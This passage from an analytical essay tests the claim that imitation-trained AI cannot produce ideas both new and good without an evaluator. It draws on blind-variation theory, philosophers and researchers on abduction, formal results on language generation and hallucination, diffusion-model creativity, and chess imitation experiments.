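Cziko extended the theory to antibodies, brain development, culture and computer programs. In another chapter of his book, "From Providence Through Instruction to Selection", he observes that biologists tended to explain such things first by instruction, in which the environment shapes an organism directly, and only later by selection. For example, they thought bacteria became resistant to antibacterial agents by adapting to them, until Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found that the resistant bacteria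 had arisen by chance before exposure.

Still, Cziko thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that only selection can make something fit its surroundings. One of his counterexamples is backpropagation. He counts it as instruction rather than selection because the error in the output determines which way to push each weight, so the process doesn't produce many candidate networks and discard most of them. He adds that such training can get stuck at a poor solution, and that the remedy is to start again from new random weights, which brings back blind variation. Sutton, in his interview with Sequoia Capital, called the same algorithm a tester of randomly generated features. The two men disagree mostly about labels, since both think random weights supply the novelty.

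Cziko's other example is closer to Sutton's view of imitation. Copying a program onto a second computer gives that machine new abilities without any trial and error, but it creates no new knowledge, because a programmer had already found and removed the bugs. Sutton is right about supervised learning if it only transfers knowledge in this way, but the comparison fails if supervised learning sometimes produces something that was not in the examples.

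### What "blind" means

A variation can be blind without being random. Cziko describes a thief who has stolen a bank card and needs its four-digit code. The thief could try every code in order from 0000 to 9999, with no random choices. Each attempt would still be blind, because the thief has no idea which code will work and a failed attempt gives no clue about which to try next.

Simonton admits that he added to the confusion, because he used to treat "blind" as meaning "random" and call the theory Darwinian. Campbell had never required randomness, and his 1960 paper didn't cite Darwin. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that the person does not yet have good reason to think the idea will work. The word never caught on.

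The quarrel lasted so long, according to Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, perhaps because neither side had defined creativity or blindness. He proposed describing each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The initial probability is high if the idea comes to mind at once. Usefulness measures how well it turns out to work, and prior knowledge measures how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. In the 2022 version of his theory, an idea is blind to the extent that prior knowledge is low, and

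creativity = (1 − initial probability) × usefulness × (1 − prior knowledge)

sightedness = initial probability × usefulness × prior knowledge.

| Idea | Initial probability | Usefulness | Prior knowledge | Sightedness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine solution, such as the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lucky first guess | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-expected idea that works | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
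| Unusual idea backed by a hunch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Discovery by pure accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The half-expected idea scores the same on both scales, so an idea can be partly guided and partly blind. This undermines Sutton's opening joke but fits his remark in the same talk that variation is partly informed and that the blind part corresponds to the discovery. Simonton's formula closely matches that remark, since 1 minus prior knowledge measures how much a person learns by testing the idea.

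*The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay in Campbell's tradition, attributes the informed part to earlier rounds of trial and error, whose successes people remember and use to guide later attempts. A language model gets many of those successes from its training data without having made the attempts itself.

Move 37 would score highly on Simonton's scale. It was very unlikely and excellent, so its creativity score was close to 1 minus the degree to which AlphaGo's networks already indicated its value. The search then supplied the rest of that information.

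AlphaFold shows how creativity in Simonton's sense differs from discovery in the ordinary sense. If biologists have learned that a certain class of AlphaFold predictions is right nine times in ten, their prior knowledge about the next such prediction is about 0.9. Its creativity therefore cannot exceed 0.1, however strange or important the protein is. Yet if the prediction is right, they have learned something nobody knew before. Simonton gives good reason to think that creative ideas, as he defines them, need testing. But Sutton's claim requires that all new knowledge come from such ideas, which Simonton doesn't show.

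### Are experts blind, and do ideas compete?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg, who once called the theory a "conventional religious faith", objected that creative people direct their search too well for it to be called "blind". A chemist looking for a catalyst, for example, does not test elements in an arbitrary order.

Simonton replies that blind variation begins where expertise is no longer enough. Experts can solve routine problems and rule out hopeless ideas without trying them. No chemist today, for example, would try to explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But James Watson's expertise only partly guided his work on DNA. According to Simonton, Watson was using models to find out how the four bases (the chemical units that carry the genetic code) lined up inside the double helix. He knew that one of four available combinations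 would work but not which, so his prior knowledge about each was about 0.25. He did not use Chargaff's rules, which concern the proportions of the bases and would have guided him much better.

This seems a fair answer to Sternberg, but it makes the theory less bold. If blindness comes in degrees, hardly anyone would deny that discovery involves some of it, and the dispute is about how much. The dispute over language models is also one of degree. Goldberg objects that evaluation during training already shapes what a model produces, which implies that the model's guesses are much less blind than Sutton supposes.

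Simonton's theory, like Sutton's, is open to the suspicion that it is true by definition. Simonton concedes that it can look like a tautology, because he derives the need for testing from his definition of creativity. But he says it would fail as a general theory of exceptional creativity if evidence showed that highly creative people usually get their best ideas on the first try. The theory predicts that they will produce many useless ideas, with good ones scattered unpredictably among them, and will often return to ideas they had set aside. He finds this pattern in Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, but admits that single cases cannot confirm the theory and that a proper test would need a large, representative sample of well-documented creative work.

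Other critics denied that creative thought is a Darwinian process, including Subrata Dasgupta, a computer scientist who studies creativity, and the psychologist Liane Gabora. Gabora argued that natural selection needs many distinct variants to exist at the same time, whereas a person has one thought after another, and each thought changes the standard for judging the next.

Simonton answers that he added the comparison himself and that the theory doesn't depend on it. Variants can also come one at a time, as when an animal learns by trial and error. Bickhard and Campbell, in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, likewise hold that explanations by variation and selection can be separated from biology and applied to other cases in which one thing comes to fit another.

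But this does not answer all of Gabora's objection. If each thought corrects the one before, the thinker is doing more than sorting through independent guesses. Simonton accepts this for mathematical methods that improve a rough answer step by step, and says their steps do not count as independent blind variations. Much of an AI agent's work is similar. When Claude Code reads an error message and repairs the line that caused it, it uses the failed attempt to find what to change next. In such cases, evaluation helps produce the next candidate as well as judge the last one.

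### Learning without trial and error

Godfrey-Smith raises the more basic difficulty that animals can learn useful things without testing anything. In classical conditioning, Pavlov's dogs heard a bell before each meal and came to expect food when it rang. Godfrey-Smith calls animals that can learn this way "Humean creatures", after the philosopher David Hume, and they include a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. He thinks an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn which events predict which others and make good use of this knowledge.

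Training a base model resembles learning by association, since the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. Godfrey-Smith also argues that prediction, though useful, doesn't by itself produce new behaviour, which fits Sutton's claim. Suppose an animal that learns only by association happens to press a lever, and food arrives. It can learn to expect food after a press, but that gives it no reason to press the lever again.

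However, Godfrey-Smith describes another kind of learner that might escape this limit. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature learns to look for fruit on windy days. A creature that understood the cause could think of shaking the branch itself, and succeed on its first try. He calls such animals "Pearlian", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a theory of causal reasoning. In a puzzle-box experiment designed to test for this ability, two-year-old children passed and New Caledonian crows failed.

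Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether the children ran a test in their heads. If they did, Dennett can call them Popperian and keep his theory. If they didn't, understanding causes can produce an action that is new and good without generating and testing, at least at that moment. The corresponding question for language models is whether learning to predict text teaches them what would happen if someone intervened, or only what usually follows what.

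### Zahavy and the missing hypothesis

Some researchers who share Sutton's doubts about language models think the models lack something other than an evaluator. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, thinks the gap is in coming up with new hypotheses. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction combines the rule that rain wets the street with the fact that it rained to conclude that the street is wet. Induction arrives at the rule from many rainy days and wet streets. Abduction starts from a wet street and proposes that it rained, or proposes a new rule. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produces new axioms, the starting assumptions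 of a theory.

Zahavy's test case is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted the observations extremely well. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and adding a planet would have been a much simpler repair than replacing Newton's account of space and time. Zahavy considers this a problem for the theory that discovery is data compression, the search for a short program that accounts for many observations.

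Einstein started instead from an imagined experience. A person falling from a roof feels no weight, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity are physically equivalent, at least locally. Zahavy accepts that a current language model, given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He also accepts that it might even detect on its own that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light. But he denies that it could come up with the equivalence principle. To do that, he thinks, an AI would need to be able to act in a physically consistent simulated world, for example by cutting the cable of a lift, and not merely watch videos of falling objects.

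The history partly supports Zahavy, since a poor fit between theory and data did not prompt Einstein's work. But Einstein was dissatisfied with Newton's theory because gravity acting instantly at a distance clashed with the new physics of fields. Someone could build an evaluator that penalized such conflicts as well as bad predictions. Experiments had also produced a clue by showing, to about one part in a billion, that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on. Newton's theory did not explain why they match.

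The later part of the story also looks very much like variation and selection. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, tried different ways of writing the equations and came close to the right one. They rejected it because they wrongly believed that it failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity. Einstein worked on an inferior version for two years, then returned to his earlier approach and finished the theory in November 1915. Simonton predicts this kind of return to an abandoned idea. The episode also shows that a faulty evaluator can delay a discovery for years, even when the right candidate has already been proposed.

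Above all, one physicist's discovery cannot establish what a whole class of machines is structurally incapable of doing. Einstein may have needed to imagine falling, but that doesn't show that there is no other way to reach the same principle. Research on language models' capacity for abduction is still at an early stage. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes this capacity as poorly understood and introduces a test for it called Elenchos.

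### Wolf and the missing question

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the difficulty comes even earlier, in finding the right question. In a 2025 blog post, "The Einstein AI Model", he wrote that an Einstein in a data centre would have to ask questions that nobody else had thought of or dared to ask. He told Fortune that in science "asking the question is the hard part" and that the answer is often quite obvious afterwards (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*). He thought the person who invented Go achieved more than a system that masters it.

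Wolf's explanation is close to the first half of Sutton's argument. He said that models predict the most likely thing, but that in nearly all great discoveries and works of art, people want the most interesting thing. This oversimplifies how models work, because sampling often produces less likely words and reinforcement learning can change which words are likely. Answers also aren't always obvious once someone has asked the question. Astronomers puzzled over Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein explained it. Wolf could reply that they had been asking the wrong question, which was where to find a missing planet.

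Simonton's theory suggests one way a machine might come up with questions. He calls it "problem finding" when someone firmly expects an idea to work and it fails. A system that checked its predictions against the world would find such failures, and each would raise a question. An evaluator could then supply some of what Wolf says is missing. But this would not have helped in 1907, when hardly any predictions were failing.

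### Would an evaluator be enough?

On Sutton's account, a language model can take part in discovery by supplying variation, as long as something evaluates its output and keeps the best. Zahavy and Wolf would agree only where somebody has already set the framework or asked the question. Zahavy says that AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs, is excellent at optimizing within a fixed framework but needs a measure of progress to follow. He similarly objects that The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that tries to automate whole research projects, recombines existing concepts to improve its scores. Sutton lists AlphaProof among the systems that have made discoveries, but Zahavy treats it as a success of deduction. When people have already posed a conjecture, an AI proof of it is good evidence about evaluators but little evidence about Wolf's claim.

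Zahavy limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he says, an AI would need another way to explore the abstract structures it reasons about, although it would still have to make the abductive jump. He and Sutton agree that a system must be able to act and see the results, not just read, but for different reasons. Sutton wants the results to show which ideas are good, whereas Zahavy wants the simulation to suggest the idea in the first place. Sutton doesn't think people have to supply the questions, since an agent built to his OaK design would set its own sub-problems, but the three steps in his talk don't include this.

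One experiment could distinguish the three views. Researchers would train a language model only on text written before 1907, have it propose a very large number of physical theories, and use an evaluator to score them for fit with the data, simplicity and consistency with the rest of physics. If Sutton's three steps are sufficient, the system should eventually find the equivalence principle, provided that the model proposes it at least occasionally and the evaluator can recognize it. Zahavy would expect the system to fail until researchers gave it a simulated world to act in. Wolf would expect it to do much better if researchers first asked it why falling feels like floating.

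The condition about recognition is harder to meet than it sounds. In 1907 the equivalence principle was a half-finished idea. It explained a known coincidence, but the definitive test, a measurement of how much the Sun bends starlight, came only after Einstein had completed the theory. Einstein judged the idea worth years of work without that test. Sutton could call that judgment an evaluator, and the general relativity case would then fit his theory. But adding an evaluator would then mean building a system that can tell which unproven ideas are worth pursuing, rather than attaching something like a proof checker or a test suite.

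## Mathematical results on novelty in generative models

Mathematicians can test the claim in Sutton's opening joke that a model that has learned only from good examples cannot produce anything both new and good. Since 2024, computer scientists have proved several theorems that bear on this claim. These theorems concern simplified learners, not full-size chatbots, but they show which assumptions the claim needs.

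### What perfect training would produce

The training penalty for each token is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so adding up these penalties over a whole document gives

−log q(document) = −log q(token 1) − log q(token 2 | token 1) − log q(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) − …

A model that learns to predict tokens therefore learns how probable each whole document is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write the training objective as the average of this penalty over documents drawn from p, the probability distribution behind the data. This distribution covers everything the source might have produced, including documents it never did.

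The average penalty is lowest when q equals p. For example, if it rains on 70 per cent of days, a forecaster who always gives rain a 70 per cent chance has an average penalty of −0.7 × log 0.7 − 0.3 × log 0.3, or about 0.61. Her average penalty would be 0.69 if she always said 50 per cent and 0.76 if she always said 90 per cent. In general, the average penalty equals the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the source is, plus a quantity that is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

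But the training program has only a finite sample from p. The model with the lowest penalty on that sample gives each training document a probability equal to its share of the sample and gives all other documents zero. After training on 1,000 different documents, it would repeat one of them at random each time. As Kalai and colleagues point out, such a model makes no errors if its training text contains none, but it fails as an estimate of p. New output therefore comes from generalization, which is how a model spreads probability from its training documents to other documents.

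An exchange in June 2026 concerned this difference between the sample and its source. One side argued that low loss (a low average penalty) rules out new ideas. François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the model learns the probability distribution of people who had new ideas. He would be right if q equalled p. People keep writing things that nobody has written before, so p gives such documents some probability, and a model that matched it would produce new ideas about as often as people do. It would also benefit from human evaluation, because researchers discard many bad ideas before they publish.

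However, low loss is poor evidence that a model matches p on rare documents that contain important new ideas. Suppose one document in a million contains such an idea, and a model makes all of these documents 1,000 times too improbable. That raises its average loss by about a millionth of log 1,000, or 0.000007 per document, which is far too little to notice. A model can come very close to the lowest possible loss whether or not it can produce new ideas, so the loss doesn't settle the argument.

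### New output that is certain to be valid

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask what a learner can do without any assumptions about probability. They describe a game between an adversary and a learner, who both know a list of infinite sets. The adversary secretly picks one set and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each one, the learner must name a member it has not yet seen. The learner never finds out whether its answers are correct, and it never sees anything from outside the set. It wins if, from some point on, all its answers are correct.

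Suppose the secret set is all the multiples of some number, and the learner has seen 12, 20 and 32. (This simplifies one of their examples.) The number could be 4, 2 or 1, since only those divide all three. The learner can't tell which, but every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2 and of 1, so 40 belongs to the set in every case. The learner can therefore produce a new number that is certain to be valid, without negative examples or an evaluator. It can't be sure of 42, which does not belong if the secret number is 4. In the terms of Sutton's novel-or-good argument, 40 is new even though it follows the data, and producing it requires no randomness.

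The learner can't always be certain in this way. Suppose the secret set is instead an evenly spaced sequence plus a finite number of strays, such as 12, 20, 28, 36 and so on, plus 7 and 99. Every number the learner has seen so far could be a stray, so it can't be certain that any unseen number is in the set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's strategy is to take the gap between the two largest numbers seen and add it to the largest. After seeing 7, 12, 20 and 99, the learner adds the gap of 79 to 99 and answers 178, which is wrong. But once it has seen two numbers above 99, all its answers are right. If the two largest are 108 and 116, for example, it answers 124.

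The learner never detects that it has reached this point. From then on it produces only new, valid answers, though it cannot verify that they are valid. Sutton describes a similar generator at the end of his talk, but here the inability to recognize valid answers eventually does no harm, because the learner no longer produces invalid ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the learner can win whenever the list is countable, which means that someone could number its sets 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. An obvious method is to work down the list and stick with each set until an example rules it out. This fails if a set that is too large comes early, because examples from a smaller set inside it will never contradict it. Their learner therefore favours narrow sets:

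1. After t examples, it looks at the first t sets on the list and keeps those that contain every example.
2. Among these, it picks out each set that lies wholly inside all the surviving sets before it on the list.
3. It answers from the last set that it picked out.

The true set eventually joins this nested chain permanently. Every later set in the chain is a subset of the true set, so from then on the answers all belong to the true set.

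The list takes the place of an evaluator. The learner can check whether an item belongs to any given set on the list, but not whether it belongs to the secret set. The list may be very broad, such as every set that computer programs with a given memory limit can produce, but it has to include the secret set. Tom Zahavy thinks the hard part of discovery is coming up with the hypothesis. Anyone who agrees can fairly object that the theorem assumes this part is already done.

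Feedback still helps. For a finite list of candidate sets, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some fixed number of examples is always enough, whichever set the adversary picks. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (November 2026) also lets the learner ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions about what belongs to the secret set. It proves that with f questions, the learner needs no more examples than the bound for the hardest list left after removing f candidates. For finite lists, an evaluator therefore reduces the number of examples needed, but the learner could succeed without one.

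### Validity against breadth

The preference for narrow sets limits how much of a language a generator covers. In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a program that only writes sentences calling a generator good, adding one more "very" each time. All of its output is valid English and nearly all of it is new, but it covers almost none of what English can express.

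Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They required full breadth: as examples accumulate, the generator's possible outputs must come to include every unseen member of the set and nothing else. For most interesting lists, no generator of a very general type can achieve this. The type includes any program that writes one token at a time, even a language model connected to a code interpreter. A generator with exactly the right range of outputs would reveal which set is the secret one, and Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for those lists, no learner can identify it from valid examples alone.

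If the learner also sees examples marked as invalid, full breadth becomes possible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues take this to suggest that feedback after the first stage of training can be crucial, which is close to Sutton's view that imitation needs evaluation. But their impossibility result concerns covering everything without error, and a discovery requires much less. A mathematician who could prove half of the theorems in a field and never asserted a false one would be very successful.

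Kleinberg and Wei's *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) puts the members of the secret set in order, for example by importance, and measures what share of the first n members the learner names before the adversary reveals them, as n grows. Their first method guaranteed an eighth. Their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the guarantee to a half. No learner that chooses without randomness can guarantee more, because the adversary can always reveal the next most important member first. Cai and colleagues showed that a learner that chooses partly at random can reach 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, against an adversary that fixed its order in advance. The learner can go beyond its examples, but its share is limited because the adversary reveals many of the members first.

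All these learners must eventually stop making mistakes. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) relaxes that rule for an adversary that withholds much of the set forever. Its learner is cautious in most rounds, but in the others it outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings. In the paper's example, it does this in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. That is only 19 times in the first million rounds, so the share of mistakes falls toward zero. If the adversary reveals a tenth of the set, a learner that must stop making mistakes can be sure of covering only a twentieth of the set, whereas the paper's learner eventually covers at least nine-tenths.

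This is blind variation in Donald Campbell's sense, but with no selection afterwards. The learner tries everything in order and gets no feedback on which attempts were valid. The method is also too slow to be practical, because on that schedule the thousandth exploratory string comes in round 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

Some collections contain so many sets that even an infinite list could not include them all. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for some of these collections, a learner can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making mistakes forever, although the mistakes can become vanishingly rare. With other collections, every learner fails, because the adversary can arrange its examples so that the learner never gives a correct answer. So whether a learner can succeed without feedback depends on how much it knows at the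 start about what the truth could be.

### When a new statement is probably false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make the strongest formal case for equating novelty with hallucination, as Sutton does. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements absent from its training data, and its hallucination rate as the probability it gives to false statements. If the training data are all true, a model cannot hallucinate without innovating. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, assuming that true statements are rare and that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

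Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million statements the model has not seen. The theorem implies at least a 90 per cent chance that 99 per cent or more of the model's new output is false.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption, which amounts to assuming that the data contain nothing to learn about unseen cases. This assumption fails in the number game, where after 12, 20 and 32 the number 40 is certain to be valid and 42 is not. The result extends, in a weaker form that depends on r, to cases in which some unseen statements are up to r times more likely than average, so it still applies to a model that has only a few weak clues. But the rules of spelling or arithmetic provide much stronger clues than that.

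Das and Srivastava also experimented with very simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one to six words. They trained these on 2,350 short customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely tracked the share that were new. This is unsurprising for models that use so few of the preceding words, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

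A better distinction is whether the facts follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example of facts that don't. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate relies on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates the total probability of things not seen. Spelling does follow patterns, and language models rarely misspell words, even in new sentences.

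The central theorem of Kalai and colleagues links producing errors to failing to recognize them. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid examples drawn from p and half are errors chosen at random. A base model can take this test if someone counts an item as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then, leaving out two corrections that are often small,

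share of the model's output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged.

Kalai and colleagues use this inequality to show why base models make errors. No model can do well on the test for birthdays missing from its data, so it will generate false ones. But the inequality also implies that a base model that makes few errors must do well on the test, which is awkward for Sutton's claim. If only 10 per cent of the model's output is wrong, its probabilities must misjudge no more than about 5 per cent of the test items. So supervised learning that produces a good generator also produces an evaluator of sorts. The evaluator may be weak, because random errors are easier to spot than plausible ones. Whether models can use it to judge their own answers to hard questions has to be tested experimentally.

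The theory therefore supports Sutton's view that novelty is hallucination for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or the result of an experiment to which no existing data are relevant, but not where the data contain a pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, yet it would correctly answer sums that nobody has written down.

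Das and Srivastava suggest that hallucination follows from innovation when there is no feedback about meaning, and that feedback could reduce hallucination while innovation continues. This interpretation of their result fits Sutton's argument about the missing evaluator better than it fits his joke.

### How image generators compose new pictures

Researchers have traced the source of novelty in working image generators. Many of these generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds noise to example images until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process step by step. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the puzzle that a network that learned this task perfectly could only reproduce its training images. At each step, it would calculate how likely the noisy picture was to have come from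 each training image, and move the picture toward each one in proportion to that likelihood. The closer the picture came to one training image, the stronger that image's pull would become, until the two matched exactly.

A perfect diffusion model would start each run from fresh random noise and still never produce anything new, which contradicts Sutton's explanation of novelty as the product of randomness.

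Real models produce new images because they learn the task imperfectly. Kamb and Ganguli identified two causes in convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. Such a network adjusts each pixel based on a limited patch around it (locality) and treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the image (equivariance). Each region therefore moves toward the training patch it most resembles, and different regions can come to resemble parts of different training images.

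In the simplest example, the training set has only two images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model would produce only those two. A model limited to three-by-three-pixel patches can produce any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this theory into formulas that generate images without any training, apart from a patch size that they set by measuring trained networks. They gave the formulas and the trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures using r², which is 1 for perfect agreement. On four sets of small images, the median r² for the best-matched network was between 0.90 and 0.96. For a network with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another, the median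 was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the model only memorizes. Attention often seemed to turn the patchwork into a recognizable object, so the theory is a less complete account of larger image generators, which rely on attention.

The same mechanism explains the familiar fault of extra limbs. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formulas predicted these mistakes too. In the late stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so the network draws one leg without information about how many others there are. As with the toy cars, recombining parts becomes unreliable when the parts depend on each other, and nothing in the process sorts the good pictures from the bad.

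### Value and time

The number 40 is new and valid, but nobody would call it a discovery. A program that prints 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on would meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's condition for generating true statements of arithmetic without ever printing an interesting one.

The density results come closest to dealing with value, because the order of the members can represent their importance. Cai and colleagues proved that a learner can guarantee a density of one half under several rankings at once, which would suit users who disagree about what matters. But the learner has to know the rankings. Nobody can rank the unproved theorems of mathematics by importance, and doing so would require much of the evaluation that Sutton considers missing.

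Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner is guaranteed to succeed after a finite number of examples, but if the list of candidate languages is infinite, there may be no way to bound that number in advance. A learner could therefore satisfy the theorem even if it needed more text than humanity will ever write.

Real training is easier than the basic game in one way, because the adversary tries to make the model's task as hard as possible and most people who write training text do not. It is harder in two other ways. Some training text is false, whereas the adversary may show only valid examples, and no one can give the model a list that is sure to contain the truth. The theorems show that novelty without an evaluator is possible in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it a trained language model achieves.

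## Experiments on whether imitation can exceed its sources

### Chess models that outplayed the people they copied

Models trained only to imitate weak chess players played better than any of those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took their data from Lichess, a free chess site whose public records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. A player rated 1,500 can expect to score about 95 per cent against one rated 1,000.

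Each model had 50 million weights and learned by predicting the next character in written records of games. It was given no board, rules or reward for winning, and it used no search program to look ahead during play. These models therefore count as pure generative AI.

The researchers had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and calculated its rating from the results. The first two models reached ratings of roughly 1,500 at a sampling temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always makes its most likely move. Neither outplayed its sources at a temperature of 1.

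At a temperature of 1, a model that has matched its data perfectly makes each move as often as the players did, so its average result is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most common move more often. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players choose the best move and 10 per cent choose each of six worse ones. The model plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73 per cent of the time at 0.5, and practically always at 0.001.

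In effect, the low temperature makes the model choose the players' most common move. This works because weak players make different mistakes, so no single mistake is very common. It works even with only one player, if that player's mistakes are random. But if 60 per cent of players make the same mistake, the model will make it every time.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by having Stockfish analyse 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to about 40 per cent. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

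The third model did not play better than the players it imitated. The researchers argue that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes extra random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. Stronger players agree more, including on their mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer errors. The data fit this explanation, since in positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1,500 varied less in their moves than the weaker groups did. With only three groups, though, this evidence is suggestive at best.

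The ratings are also somewhat indirect, because the team rated Stockfish by playing it against other chess programs on Lichess and then rated the models against Stockfish. An error of 50 points would not matter much for a model that gained several hundred.

### Why better play is not yet a new idea

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, says people are often confused about how an imitator could outperform its expert, and answers that imitators are not generally designed to. The chess models nevertheless outperformed their sources. This poses a problem for the novel-or-good argument, because the output that followed the data most closely was better than the data, and adding randomness made it worse.

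The models' games were also new. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every game reaches a position that no earlier game contains, so the models were choosing sensible moves in positions that were not in their training data. This is the toy-car kind of novelty, in which familiar parts fit together in an unfamiliar order.

Low-temperature sampling is a poor way to find surprising solutions because it works like a vote, suppressing rare choices whether they are foolish or brilliant. A model that had learned how rarely people would play AlphaGo's move 37 would essentially never play it at a temperature of 0.001. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is "just denoising of errors" and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

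Later chess networks imitate much stronger players. The strongest network that plays without searching ahead imitates the output of a search program, and networks of this kind can play at up to the level of a human master. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) examined the chess puzzles that this network got wrong and found that the winning move was its second choice in 71 per cent of them. In those puzzles the network had a good move available but chose another, which is closer to Sutton's missing-evaluator argument than to his joke.

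### Answers that none of the sources knew

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines other ways an imitator might surpass its sources. The researchers built a large collection of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could already know them. They then simulated experts who each knew part of the collection, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

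The first experiment repeated the voting result. Each of 100 experts knew 20 per cent of the facts and made their own errors about the rest. A model trained on all of them answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

A second set of experts had the same misconceptions as one another, so a simple vote would have failed. The model could still be nearly perfect, even when each expert knew just 1 per cent of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This is roughly how a chatbot can be competent in both law and cryptography. None of this knowledge is new, since at least one expert knew the answer to each question.

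The third experiment bears most directly on discovery. Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with a billion weights on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that one expert could work out alone. They then tested it on two-step facts that required knowledge from two different experts. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born, but neither alone could complete a sentence about the birthplace of the company's founder.

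The model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing by simple association. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised its score to 37 per cent. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, for example by naming the founder first, it got over 60 per cent right.

These answers were true, and no source in the training data contained them. They also did not depend on randomness or an evaluator, so they count against the claim that such output is impossible. But the researchers chose every question, and Thomas Wolf considers choosing the question the hardest part. Once someone has asked the question, the answer follows from combining two known facts. Much useful research combines known facts in this way, and doing so may be very valuable in a literature of millions of papers. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover what they call "skill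 discovery", and it is hard to see how a set of experts who already know all the pieces could test for it.

### Measuring originality with artificial tasks

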